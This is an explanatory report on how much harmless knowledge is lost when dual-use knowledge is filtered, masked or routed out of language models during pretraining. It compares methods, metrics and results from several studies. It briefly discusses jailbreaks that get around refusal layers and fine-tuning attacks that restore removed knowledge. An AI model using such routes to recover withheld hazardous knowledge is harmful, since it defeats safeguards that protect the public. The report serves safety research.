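# How much benign knowledge is lost when dual-use knowledge is masked or routed out of a language model

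## What does it mean to mask or route out knowledge, and what is collateral loss?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from training on enormous collections of text, some of which could help a person do serious harm. To keep dangerous knowledge out of the finished model, a developer can intervene during training by removing documents, masking single words so that the model does not learn to produce them, or routing whatever the model learns from risky text into a part of the network that the developer later deletes. Each method also removes some harmless knowledge, and developers need to know how much when choosing between them.

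The knowledge in question is mostly dual-use, meaning that it can be used for good or harm. Knowledge of virology can help one person create a vaccine and another design a deadly pathogen. Knowledge of cybersecurity can help an engineer patch a flaw in a program or an intruder exploit it. Both examples come from *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a research post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an all-or-nothing choice between releasing the capability to everyone, which means accepting some misuse, and withholding it, which means losing the vaccines and patches.

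### How a model comes to know things

A language model predicts the next word in a text from the words before it. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model repeatedly makes such predictions across a very large body of text. The model actually predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, though in English most tokens correspond fairly closely to words.

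The cross-entropy loss for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word is "all", the loss is about 0.82 (using natural logarithms); if it is "that", about 2.53. Averaged over many pages on a subject, the loss shows how badly the model predicts text on that subject, and researchers often use it as a rough measure of how little the model knows about it.

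A model's parameters are the numbers that determine its predictions. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model reads a batch of text and makes predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. The gradient gives how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and the training algorithm uses it to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls. Masking and routing both depend on the separation between the two passes, because a developer can let the model read a token in the forward pass and then control which parameters, if any, change because of it.

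The network learns facts by the same process. To predict "Virginia Woolf" after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", it has to encode in its parameters who wrote the book. It learns a step in a hazardous laboratory procedure the same way, and the loss does not distinguish between the two kinds of knowledge.

### Why developers act during pretraining

Most safeguards are added after a model has learned dangerous knowledge. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, and output classifiers are separate models that screen what it writes. Roland and colleagues, in a blog summary of their work, call these "behavioral layers on top of knowledge the model still has". A jailbreak, which is a prompt crafted to get around such a layer, can still draw out that knowledge.

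The weakness is worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them. Users can also fine-tune a copy, which means training it further on data they choose. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo the existing techniques for making open-weight models resist tampering.

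Developers can also try to erase the knowledge after pretraining, which is called unlearning, but this has worked poorly so far. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, point out that existing methods can struggle to eliminate harmful content without impairing other abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, attribute the difficulty to models' internal organisation, which makes it hard to remove one capability once the model has learned it.

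This makes it appealing to act earlier, during pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesised that an attacker would find it much harder to draw harmful behaviour out of a model that never learned the material. But they also document that a model without the knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it in the prompt or a search tool fetches it, so none of the pretraining methods is a complete defence.

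They are also hard to reverse. A developer can relax a refusal rule for a vetted laboratory in an afternoon, but teaching a model what it never learned takes more training. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer who wants one version with advanced virology and one without has to train two models. If a filter also removes half of ordinary microbiology, every user of that model lacks that knowledge.

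Some kind of filtering is already common at the leading AI companies. Masking and routing for this purpose are still mostly research methods, and Anthropic has not applied its newest form of routing to any production model.

### One article, four treatments

Suppose the training collection contains a 1,000-token article about a new vaccine. Nearly all of it is harmless material on how the immune system responds, how the trials went and how cold the doses have to stay. Two sentences in the middle, totaling 50 tokens, explain how a laboratory altered the virus so that it spread more easily. The developer would prefer that the public model not learn them. The table covers the case where the developer's classifier, the program that flags risky text, flags both sentences.

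| Treatment | What the model reads | What it learns from | What remains after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | None of the article | None of the article | Nothing from the article, harmless or hazardous |
| Token loss masking | All 1,000 tokens | Predicting the 950 harmless tokens | The harmless content, and perhaps some grasp of the two sentences as context |
| Token removal | 950 tokens and 50 placeholders | Predicting the 950 harmless tokens | The harmless content, learned from a text with a hole in it |
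| Gradient routing, then ablation | All 1,000 tokens | All 1,000 tokens, with flagged text steered into removable parameters | What the other parameters learned |

Document filtering is the simplest of the four. Chen and colleagues had a classifier score every document for harmfulness, dropped those above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues added a first check that takes less compute, sending only documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words to the classifier. A vaccine article would very likely reach the classifier ("pathogen" is one of the terms), and its score would then determine whether it was kept. Whatever the threshold, the filter must either remove the article's 950 harmless tokens along with the 50 hazardous ones or keep them all. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work on data cleaning which found that undesired tokens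 often appear in otherwise benign documents.

Filtering removes a particular kind of text, but the filtered model need not train on less text overall. Chen and colleagues drew on a larger initial pool so that their filtered and unfiltered collections had the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained for slightly more than one pass through their filtered data to match the token count of the unfiltered run.

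Token loss masking is finer-grained. The model processes the whole article and makes a prediction at every position, but training ignores the loss at the 50 flagged positions, so it doesn't push any parameter towards producing those words. The two hazardous sentences can still shape the model indirectly, because they are part of the context it uses to predict the harmless sentence that follows. The gradient from that prediction favours any internal representation of the hazardous sentences that makes the prediction more accurate.

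Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use this effect deliberately in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on a mix that included toxic Reddit posts, with the loss masked on the toxic passages. The resulting model's internal states separated toxic from harmless comments better than those of a model trained on the same posts in the ordinary way, and its output did not become more toxic. This is useful for content moderation, but it seems undesirable for a passage on making a virus more transmissible, where the model could still learn what the masking was meant to keep out. The result may not carry over to laboratory technique, though, because toxicity is a matter of tone as much as of knowledge.

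Token removal prevents that leak by replacing each flagged token with a placeholder, and it also ignores the loss at those positions. But this can make the remaining text less coherent. If the next sentence of the article begins "This change also affected...", the description of the change is gone, and the model has to learn from a harmless sentence that no longer quite makes sense. Rathi and Radford tested both variants because it was not obvious which problem would matter more.

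Either way, the classifier has to judge words one at a time, which is difficult because a word's subject can depend on the surrounding text. "Virus", for example, may belong to virology or to computer security.

Gradient routing leaves the training text unchanged but controls which parameters learn from it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The developer reserves some parameters for flagged text. The model learns to predict this text like any other, but the resulting updates go mostly or entirely to the reserved parameters. After training, the developer sets those parameters to zero, a step called ablation, which removes what they held. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, block all updates from flagged text to the general parameters, whereas Roland and colleagues let some through, which helps the model learn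 the subject but isolates that knowledge less well.

What happens to the 950 harmless tokens depends on whether the developer labels single tokens or whole documents. Cloud and colleagues' definition allows both. With token labels, only the two hazardous sentences go to the reserved parameters. But Shilov and colleagues sorted whole Wikipedia articles by subject, and Roland and colleagues labelled text by the dataset it came from. Under a scheme like theirs, a flagged vaccine article goes entirely to the reserved parameters, and ablation deletes what the model learned from the harmless text along with the hazardous knowledge. So routing is not automatically more precise than filtering. Its main advantages are that it can cope better with hazardous text the classifier missed, and that the developer can keep the reserved parameters in a copy for trusted users, which filtering does not allow.

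### What counts as collateral loss

The forget set is the text or subject matter that the developer wants the model not to know. The retain set is everything the model should still handle as well as before. In the vaccine article, the two hazardous sentences belong to the forget set and the rest belongs to the retain set. Roland and colleagues use "retain set" more narrowly, for the dual-use subjects that a given version of the model keeps, and call general text the "core". Under the broader definition above, the retain set also includes the core.

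Adjacent knowledge is the part of the retain set that lies closest to the forget set. The developer decides where to draw the line between the two sets. Rathi and Radford try to remove medicine and treat biology as adjacent knowledge to preserve, while Shilov and colleagues try to remove biology itself. A fall in biology performance is therefore collateral loss in the first experiment but the intended result in the second, so a figure for "biology" means little unless the reader knows whether biology was in the forget set or the retain set.

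Collateral loss is the drop in performance on the retain set, including adjacent knowledge, caused by removing the forget set. It is a property of the trained model, and the amount of text discarded predicts it only loosely. Dropping one vaccine article has no measurable effect if a thousand others cover the same immunology, but dropping every article that mentions a pathogen might cause a large loss. A method can also cause collateral loss without discarding any harmless text, for instance by taking up parameters that general knowledge could have used.

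This kind of damage is easy to miss in an average score. If adjacent knowledge makes up 1% of a test and accuracy there falls by 20 percentage points, the overall score falls by only 0.2 points, which most people would read as noise. Chen and colleagues therefore tested harmless chemistry and biology questions separately when they filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main harm from filtering too aggressively showed up on those questions. Some loss may be unavoidable with any method, since certain dual-use capabilities could be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

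Nearly all the evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones, and much of it concerns subjects that stand in for dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. Their largest model has 1.8 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues' has 5 billion, and O'Brien and colleagues' has 6.9 billion. The biggest language models now have trillions.

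Low collateral loss is also easy to achieve if the hazardous knowledge doesn't have to be removed. A filter with a high enough threshold flags almost nothing, so it removes almost no harmless knowledge and leaves the hazardous knowledge in place. To compare the four treatments fairly, we should hold the amount of hazardous knowledge removed fixed and see which treatment loses the least harmless knowledge.

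## How can methods be compared at the same level of removal?

A comparison needs at least two scores for each model, one on the forget set and one on the retain set, because either score alone can make a poor model look like a success. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and tried to make certain story topics removable. One design they tested, DEMix, gives every subject its own module and has no large shared part. With the modules for the unwanted topics switched off, DEMix predicted those topics only about as well as an ordinary model does a quarter of the way through training, which was by far the best forget score in the experiment. But it predicted the rest of the stories no better, so its forget score came more from failing to learn anything well than from forgetting the unwanted topics.

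To compare methods at matched removal, we pick a level of performance on the forget set, find the version of each method that reaches it, and compare only how much those versions lost on the retain set. Combining the forget-set and retain-set scores into one number doesn't help much, because nobody knows how much lost microbiology is acceptable for a given amount of lost virology.

### Reading collateral loss off a curve

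The usual tool is a plot with retain loss on one axis and forget loss on the other, where each trained model is a point. The developer wants high forget loss and low retain loss. Suppose a developer has trained the following models (the numbers are invented):

| Finished model | Forget loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, nothing removed | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Method A, lenient setting | 2.70 | 3.01 |
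| Method A, medium setting | 2.90 | 3.03 |
| Method A, strict setting | 3.10 | 3.08 |
| Method B | 3.00 | 3.04 |

Method B's model forgets more than method A's medium one and is also worse on the retain set, so comparing those two rows settles nothing. But the medium and strict settings of method A lie on either side of method B's forget loss. Halfway between them, at a forget loss of 3.00, method A would have a retain loss of about 3.055. Its collateral loss at that level of removal is therefore 0.055, against 0.04 for method B, and method B is the better choice. (The real curve probably bends between the two settings, so a careful experimenter would train another model there.)

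A Pareto improvement makes at least one thing better and nothing worse. Rathi and Radford use the term for a method that reaches a lower retain loss at equal forget loss. If one method does this at every level of removal, choosing between the two is easy. But their curves of retain loss against forget loss can cross, so that one method has the lower retain loss when removal is mild and the other when it is thorough. Which method comes out better then depends on the level of removal at which we compare them.

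A sensible upper limit for the level of removal is roughly the forget loss of a model that was never trained on the knowledge being removed. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, compared how much retain performance several models lost when unlearning raised their forget loss by 0.4. They tried four to six settings of each unlearning method on every model, and stopped a run once its forget loss rose slightly above that of a model trained without the biology articles. They argue that any further rise reflects damage to the model rather than removal of biology knowledge. The same reasoning applies to masking and routing, so a method should get no extra credit for making a model worse at virology than one that never read any.

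### Finished models and checkpoints

Published trade-off curves come in two kinds that look alike when plotted. Rathi and Radford made one kind by varying the classifier's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting, once with document filtering and once with token filtering. Every point on these curves is a finished model that a developer could release, but each one requires a full pretraining run.

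Routing has settings that can work like a threshold. In GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a form of routing that Roland and colleagues developed, the developer chooses how often flagged text also updates the shared parameters. When they raised this frequency from never to always, the model got better at everything, including the topics it was supposed to lack. Each setting produces one finished model, as each threshold does.

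Shilov and colleagues drew each curve from a single training run by plotting checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at equal intervals. The curve starts at high loss on both axes and moves towards lower loss as training continues. Their form of routing, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), leaves the model slightly worse at general text, so its high biology loss might only mean that the whole model is worse. The plot rules this out, because at any given retain loss the SGTM run has a higher biology loss than the filtered runs do.

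But a checkpoint curve doesn't give the collateral loss of filtering at matched removal. The filtered models finished training with a lower general loss than SGTM did, so matching them to SGTM requires an earlier, undertrained checkpoint. In a later test of the same models, Shilov and colleagues used step 8,500 of 9,689 for their weaker filter and step 8,000 for their stricter one, although no developer would stop training at those points and release the model.

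Matching on biology loss is worse still. Both filtered models ended with a lower biology loss than SGTM, so a filtered checkpoint with the same biology loss has to come from even earlier in the run, when the model was also bad at history and geography. Those weaknesses come from lack of training and are not collateral loss from filtering. The learning rate, which is the size of the adjustments the training algorithm makes, adds to the problem because it shrinks over the course of the run. Models usually improve a good deal as it shrinks, so a checkpoint taken at 80% of a run tends to be worse than a model that the developer had planned to train for only that long.

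A better test would make the filter stricter until the finished filtered model matched SGTM's biology loss. Shilov and colleagues trained only two filtered models, one without biology articles and one also without medicine, chemistry and environment articles, and neither reached that loss. SGTM removed more biology knowledge and filtering kept more general knowledge, so the finished models don't show which method would keep more at the same level of removal.

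### From loss to compute

Even at the same level of removal, a collateral loss of 0.055 is hard for most readers to interpret. Raw losses are also hard to compare because, as Shilov and colleagues point out, reducing a loss from 10 to 9 takes much less data and compute than reducing it from 3 to 2. Researchers therefore convert losses into training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model.

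To calculate a compute penalty, Shilov and colleagues first trained ordinary models of four sizes, the larger ones on proportionally more text, and measured their loss on a subject. They then fitted a curve of the form

loss = a · C^(−b)

where C is the training compute and a and b are constants for that subject. Turning the formula round gives the compute at which an ordinary model reaches a given loss:

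C = (a / loss)^(1/b)

The compute penalty is the share of the full budget that this would save. The constant a cancels out:

compute penalty = 1 − (loss of the ordinary model / loss of the altered model)^(1/b)

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives b = 0.050 for the test loss of language models as compute grows, so the power 1/b is 20. If removal raises the loss by 2%, the ratio in the brackets is 1/1.02, and (1/1.02)^20 is about 0.67. An ordinary model could have reached that loss with about 67% of the compute, so the penalty is about 33%. The next table gives the penalty for other changes in loss, and for a subject on which loss falls faster with compute.

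| Change in loss | Penalty if b = 0.05 | Penalty if b = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% lower | −22% | −11% |
| 1% higher | 18% | 9% |
| 2% higher | 33% | 18% |
| 5% higher | 62% | 39% |
| 10% higher | 85% | 61% |

In the invented example above, with b = 0.05, the penalty at matched removal would be about 30% for method A and 23% for method B. Differences in loss that look trivial can therefore correspond to fairly large differences in penalty. But a penalty of 5% corresponds to a rise in loss of only about 0.26%, which chance differences between training runs could easily produce. Shilov and colleagues averaged three runs for this experiment.

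The penalty also depends on how well the curve fits. Because b differs between subjects, Shilov and colleagues fitted separate curves for biology, neighbouring subjects and general knowledge, each to just four models. The smallest model used about 2% of the compute of the largest, so a penalty above 98%, such as the 99% they give for SGTM on biology, comes from extending the curve below the smallest model.

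Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio, which runs the other way. They tested the ordinary model about 100 times during its training and fitted a curve L that gives its loss on a subject after s training steps:

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here A, s₀ and α are constants for that subject. The inverse, written L⁻¹, gives the number of steps the ordinary model needs to reach a given loss:

L⁻¹(loss) = (A / loss)^(1/α) − s₀

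The compute ratio is then

compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the altered model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model)

A ratio of 1 means no loss of performance, 0.9 means the altered model is as good as the ordinary one was after 90% of its training, and a ratio above 1 means the altered model is better. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 on every subject the developer wants to keep and 0 on the forget set. But even a perfectly filtered model stays above 0 on the forget set, because a model that has read no virology still learns how English sentences work from other text.

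If both measures came from the same curve, the compute ratio would be 1 minus the compute penalty. But Shilov and colleagues fit their curve through finished models of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues fit theirs through checkpoints of a single model, which has the learning-rate problem described above. So a penalty of 5% in one paper and a ratio of 0.95 in the other may not mean the same amount of damage. Rathi and Radford report a third measure, "slowdown", which is the inverse of the compute ratio, so a slowdown of 10 times corresponds to a ratio of 0.1. They base it on ordinary models of several sizes.

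### Choices that change the result

In their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues replaced the text that the filters dropped, much as Chen and colleagues had done. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so the filtered models trained on more text about culture, geography and history than the ordinary model did. The two filtered models therefore did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge, with penalties of −10% and −15%. This gain is useful to a developer who has spare text, but it doesn't measure how precisely the filters selected text to remove. In another experiment, on stories in English and Spanish, the same researchers trained the filtered model only on the remaining text, so it had no such gain.

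The effect also matters for masking, because a masked token takes up room in the training batch and uses compute, but the model doesn't learn to predict it. If a tenth of the tokens are masked, a budget of 1,000 tokens leaves only 900 to learn from, whereas document filtering with replacement leaves all 1,000. The comparison is more favourable to masking when a developer has already used all the good text available, because the filtered run must then be shorter or repeat text.

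Routing adds parameters, which also take compute to train. Roland and colleagues shortened GRAM's training to make up for this, but the correction can't be more than about 6%, because the modules have 49 million parameters and the model they attach to has 800 million. To produce five versions of the model with different subjects removed, they gave filtering five full training runs and GRAM only one. This is fair for testing how well GRAM imitates filtering, but a developer with only enough compute for one run would have to split it among the five filtered models, which would then be much worse.

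A method's average score on harmless knowledge can hide damage to knowledge adjacent to what was removed. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) note in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that researchers typically measure scaling on aggregate test sets, which produce this kind of average. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) gives reason to expect damage to adjacent knowledge. It analyses unlearning in two simple statistical models, linear and logistic regression, and finds that the damage is concentrated on examples close to the forgotten ones.

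Scoring adjacent knowledge separately from general knowledge can reverse the ranking of two methods. Shilov and colleagues' stricter filter had a better trade-off curve than their weaker one on general knowledge, but a worse one on medicine, chemistry and environment, because it had removed articles on those subjects. Rathi and Radford also test biology papers separately from papers in physics, philosophy and other fields.

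The measured damage also depends on the baseline. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* counts only damage that retraining without the forget set would have avoided. This report defines collateral loss more broadly, to include any medicine a model fails to learn because it wasn't trained on biology. The choice doesn't affect how two methods rank, because the narrower measure subtracts the same amount from both, but the broader measure is the relevant one for estimating how much a developer gives up.

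Deleting part of a network can leave it assigning extremely low probabilities to certain words, so without a correction for calibration, ablation would seem to remove more knowledge than it does. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Shilov and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. A model that gives the right token a one-in-a-billion chance has a loss of about 20.7, but it contains no less knowledge than the first.

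Shilov and colleagues correct for this with logit calibration. After training, they add one adjustable number for each token in the vocabulary, which raises or lowers that token's probability in every context. They fit these numbers to minimize forget loss plus 100 times retain loss, so that the repair doesn't damage general knowledge. The adjustment can restore the overall probability of a fairly common word like "cell", but it can't teach the model when to use it. They calibrate the filtered models in the same way to keep the comparison fair.

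They also checked the losses token by token. An average biology loss of 2.9 could mean that every token has a loss of 2.9, or that 95% of tokens have a loss of 2 and the rest a loss of 20. In the second case the model might still know most of its biology. They found that the higher loss was spread broadly across the tokens.

**Loss or test questions.** Loss depends only on the probability a model gives the right token. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, object that it ignores how that token ranks against the wrong ones. If the right token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the loss rises from 0.51 to 0.92, but a model that always picks the most likely token still answers correctly as long as no wrong token is above 0.4. If the right token's probability falls from 0.35 to 0.30 while a wrong token's rises from 0.33 to 0.36, the loss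 rises much less, but the model now answers incorrectly.

Test questions are closer to what a user would notice, but Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models were too weak for multiple-choice tests to show whether filtering had worked. Guessing on a four-option test gives about 25%, so two models that both score 25% may still differ in how much knowledge they contain, and we can't treat them as matched. This is why Rathi and Radford also had their largest models write answers to medical questions, which another model graded for relevance, coherence and correctness.

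Token loss masking leaves a model untrained on the predictions that forget loss scores, so this loss is almost bound to be high, even if the model has learned from context what the words mean. Rathi and Radford concede that loss is "somewhat 'privileged'" by masking. The advantage may be larger in their tests because they removed unrelated tokens from the test texts with the same labelling technique they had used to train the token classifier. A masked model and a document-filtered model with equal forget loss may therefore retain different amounts of the targeted knowledge, and matching them on loss would understate how much benign knowledge masking loses for a given level of removal. A multiple-choice question is a fairer measure, since the model can answer it with a single letter that was not masked in training.

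### Matching again after relearning

A model can have a high forget loss because the knowledge is missing or because it is present but suppressed. These cases are hard to tell apart without fine-tuning the model on a little forget data. In the children's story experiment, Roland and colleagues also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set. MaxEnt and filtering both had a compute ratio of 0.96 on the stories to be kept. On the removed topics, the ratio was 0.84 for MaxEnt and 0.78 for filtering, so MaxEnt seemed only slightly less thorough. After 75 steps of fine-tuning, the ratio on those topics had recovered to 0.98 for MaxEnt but only 0.87 for filtering.

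We should therefore match methods on removal after a relearning test as well as before it. The simplest way is to train every model on the same amount of forget data and use the resulting loss as the forget score. Roland and colleagues did this with real dual-use text, using about half a million tokens per subject for up to 200 passes and keeping the best result. We can plot that score against retain loss as before. The amount of forget data represents what an attacker with limited means could use, and a larger amount would restore more knowledge, even in a filtered model.

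Shilov and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, instead measure how much fine-tuning a model needs to get back to the ordinary model's loss. On this measure, a generally worse model might look robust because it learns slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues started some of the fine-tuning from undertrained filtered checkpoints whose general loss was close to SGTM's. The attack also has to be well tuned, since a badly tuned one would make any method look safe. Rathi and Radford tried several learning rates on each model and kept the one that brought the knowledge back fastest.

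Relearning is a useful check on masking in particular. If a model has learned the meaning of the masked words from context, briefly training it to predict them should lower its loss quickly.

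## How much benign knowledge is lost when whole documents are dropped?

Document filtering is the usual baseline for masking and routing. Rathi and Radford run it alongside token masking in their medical experiments, and Shilov and colleagues compare SGTM with a weak and a strict filter on Wikipedia. When a filter flags a harmless document by mistake, the model loses all of it, so the collateral loss depends first on how often the classifier makes this mistake.

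### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, because the classifier starts to flag documents with weaker signs of hazard. Hazardous documents are also rare, so a small error rate on harmless text can produce more wrong flags than right ones. Suppose that 10,000 documents in a collection of one million are hazardous (the numbers are again invented):

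| Threshold | Hazardous documents flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7,000 | 2,970 | 70% | 70% |
| Strict | 9,800 | 49,500 | 98% | 17% |

The strict threshold removes 2,800 more hazardous documents than the lenient one, but it also removes 46,530 more harmless ones, or about 17 for each additional hazardous document. A developer may still prefer the strict threshold, because a model could learn much of the knowledge the developer wants to keep out from the 3,000 hazardous documents that the lenient one misses.

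Let h be the share of documents that are hazardous, r the recall, and f the share of harmless documents that the classifier flags by mistake. Then

precision = r·h / (r·h + f·(1 − h))

With r = 0.98 and f = 0.05, as in the strict row, precision is 17% if 1% of the documents are hazardous and 92% if 36% are, even though the classifier is equally good in both cases. Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on the training data unless hazardous documents are about as common in both.

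### How much of the removed text was harmless?

O'Brien and colleagues report 44% precision at 98% recall for their keyword blocklist. Shilov and colleagues mistakenly attribute these figures to the trained hazardous-biology classifier, and write that this led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. The 8% figure also appears in the original paper.

The blocklist has 6,178 terms, which the language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted from papers on biology relevant to bioweapons. The full pipeline passes flagged documents to the classifier, but the "strong" filter drops them all, which removed 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents.

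The blocklist's 44% precision was measured on a test set that differs from the web, so it doesn't show that 56% of those documents were harmless. About 36% of the test set's 30,330 documents were hazardous, far more than on the web. Most of the set was biology papers and AI-written variations on them. The rest was about 7,700 web pages that the blocklist had already flagged and Llama had labelled. Precision was 58% without these pages and 44% with them, so the figure depends on how many the researchers happened to add.

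The web pages alone are a better guide. Llama labelled 74,865 flagged pages across the training, validation and test sets, and classified 8,538 (11%) as hazardous. The next table applies both precision figures to the strong filter.

| Precision assumed | Hazardous documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Harmless removals as a share of all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (test set) | 15.2 million | 19.3 million | 4.7% |
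| 11% (web pages only) | 3.9 million | 30.6 million | 7.5% |

If the labelled pages are typical, nearly nine in ten of the removed documents were harmless. The true proportion could be higher, because the researchers told Llama to label borderline documents as hazardous and to favour that label for technical text about COVID. The 98% recall is probably an overestimate, because the test set contained no web pages that the blocklist had missed.

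The classifier stage can be much more selective. With its threshold at 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, close to the 0.96% that Llama's labels imply were hazardous. Some agreement is unsurprising, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels. O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained with this setting but left it out of their main tests. They mostly used a threshold of 0.0105, deliberately removing too much to avoid missing hazardous text.

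At that threshold, even the two-stage filter mistakenly dropped a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, a news story about oil prices and the Omicron variant, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code. These mistakes do little harm, because the model can learn about basketball and oil from many other documents. The filter also dropped a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease and a report on why the body rejects transplanted lungs. There is less text on such subjects, and the filter probably removes much of it, because the blocklist contains terms that immunologists and molecular biologists use all the time, such as "memory b cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "taq dna polymerase".

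### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion made up an "annealing" stage, which had more research papers and other specialised text. They tried different combinations of filters for the two stages.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of harmless questions about biology close to what a bioweapon would require. Models can often guess the answers without knowing any biology, and always picking the longest option scores 46%, so the researchers removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a "cloze" version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions. MMLU is a general test covering 57 subjects.

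| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
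| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

All four filtered models scored roughly at chance on the cloze test. On multiple choice, their lead over chance was a third to a half smaller than the unfiltered model's. Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests.

The general average barely moved, and it rose in three of the four models, but it doesn't detect small losses well. The 1.8-point gain in the third row comes almost entirely from a 7-point gain on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores seem to be unstable, since the paper lists the unfiltered model's score as 47.1% in one table and 51.9% in another.

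MMLU is more informative because it tests knowledge. The two models with only the blocklist in annealing both scored 43.2%, regardless of the pretraining filter. With the classifier added in annealing, the scores were 43.9% and 44.8%. Dropping harmless documents late in training therefore seems to have lowered the score by up to 1.7 points, without removing noticeably more hazardous knowledge. Each setting was run only once, so this pattern could be chance.

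The models in the comparison also differ in more than the choice of filter. For the model in the third row, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the dropped annealing documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. This looks like an easy way to reduce collateral loss, and any developer with spare text on neighbouring subjects could do it.

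Chen and colleagues' work on filtering out content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons gives another reason to distrust classifier test scores. They compared classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. But the test documents were answers that language models had written to harmful and harmless questions. On real training data, filtering with the small classifier alone reduced the trained model's hazardous knowledge, while adding the prompted classifier as a second step slightly increased it. The researchers suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

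The small classifier was tested at several thresholds, with a separate model trained for each. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on hazardous WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of one-third of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. General knowledge, harmless science, code, prose and mathematics showed no significant drop, though the mathematics results were noisy. This is good evidence that mild filtering removes little benign knowledge. It is weaker evidence about thorough filtering, because two-thirds of a small lead remained, and a benign loss too small to reach significance could still matter next to a 2.9-point reduction in hazardous accuracy.

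Their scale for code and prose also makes drops in performance look small. A filtered model's score is 2 minus the ratio of its perplexity (the exponential of its loss) to the unfiltered model's. A score of 0.99 therefore means 1% higher perplexity, or about 0.01 more loss. For a model with a loss of 2.5, that is a 0.4% increase, which corresponds to a compute penalty of about 8% using the exponent of 0.05 from the earlier penalty table.

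### Filtering with reliable labels

In both studies, the loss of benign knowledge has two possible causes. The classifier may have dropped harmless documents, or the hazardous documents may have helped the model learn harmless subjects. An experiment with protein data comes closer to isolating the second cause, because a database records which organism each protein comes from.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models that read proteins as strings of amino acids and predict the ones that are hidden. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers removed four sets of proteins, each containing the one before:

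| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Removing all viral proteins from the training data raised the 3-billion-parameter model's loss on viral proteins by 0.173. On other proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008 at any model size. The correlation between the largest model's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory measurements fell by 0.124 for viral proteins and changed by less than 0.009 for other proteins. So the models seem to have learned very little about other proteins from viral ones.

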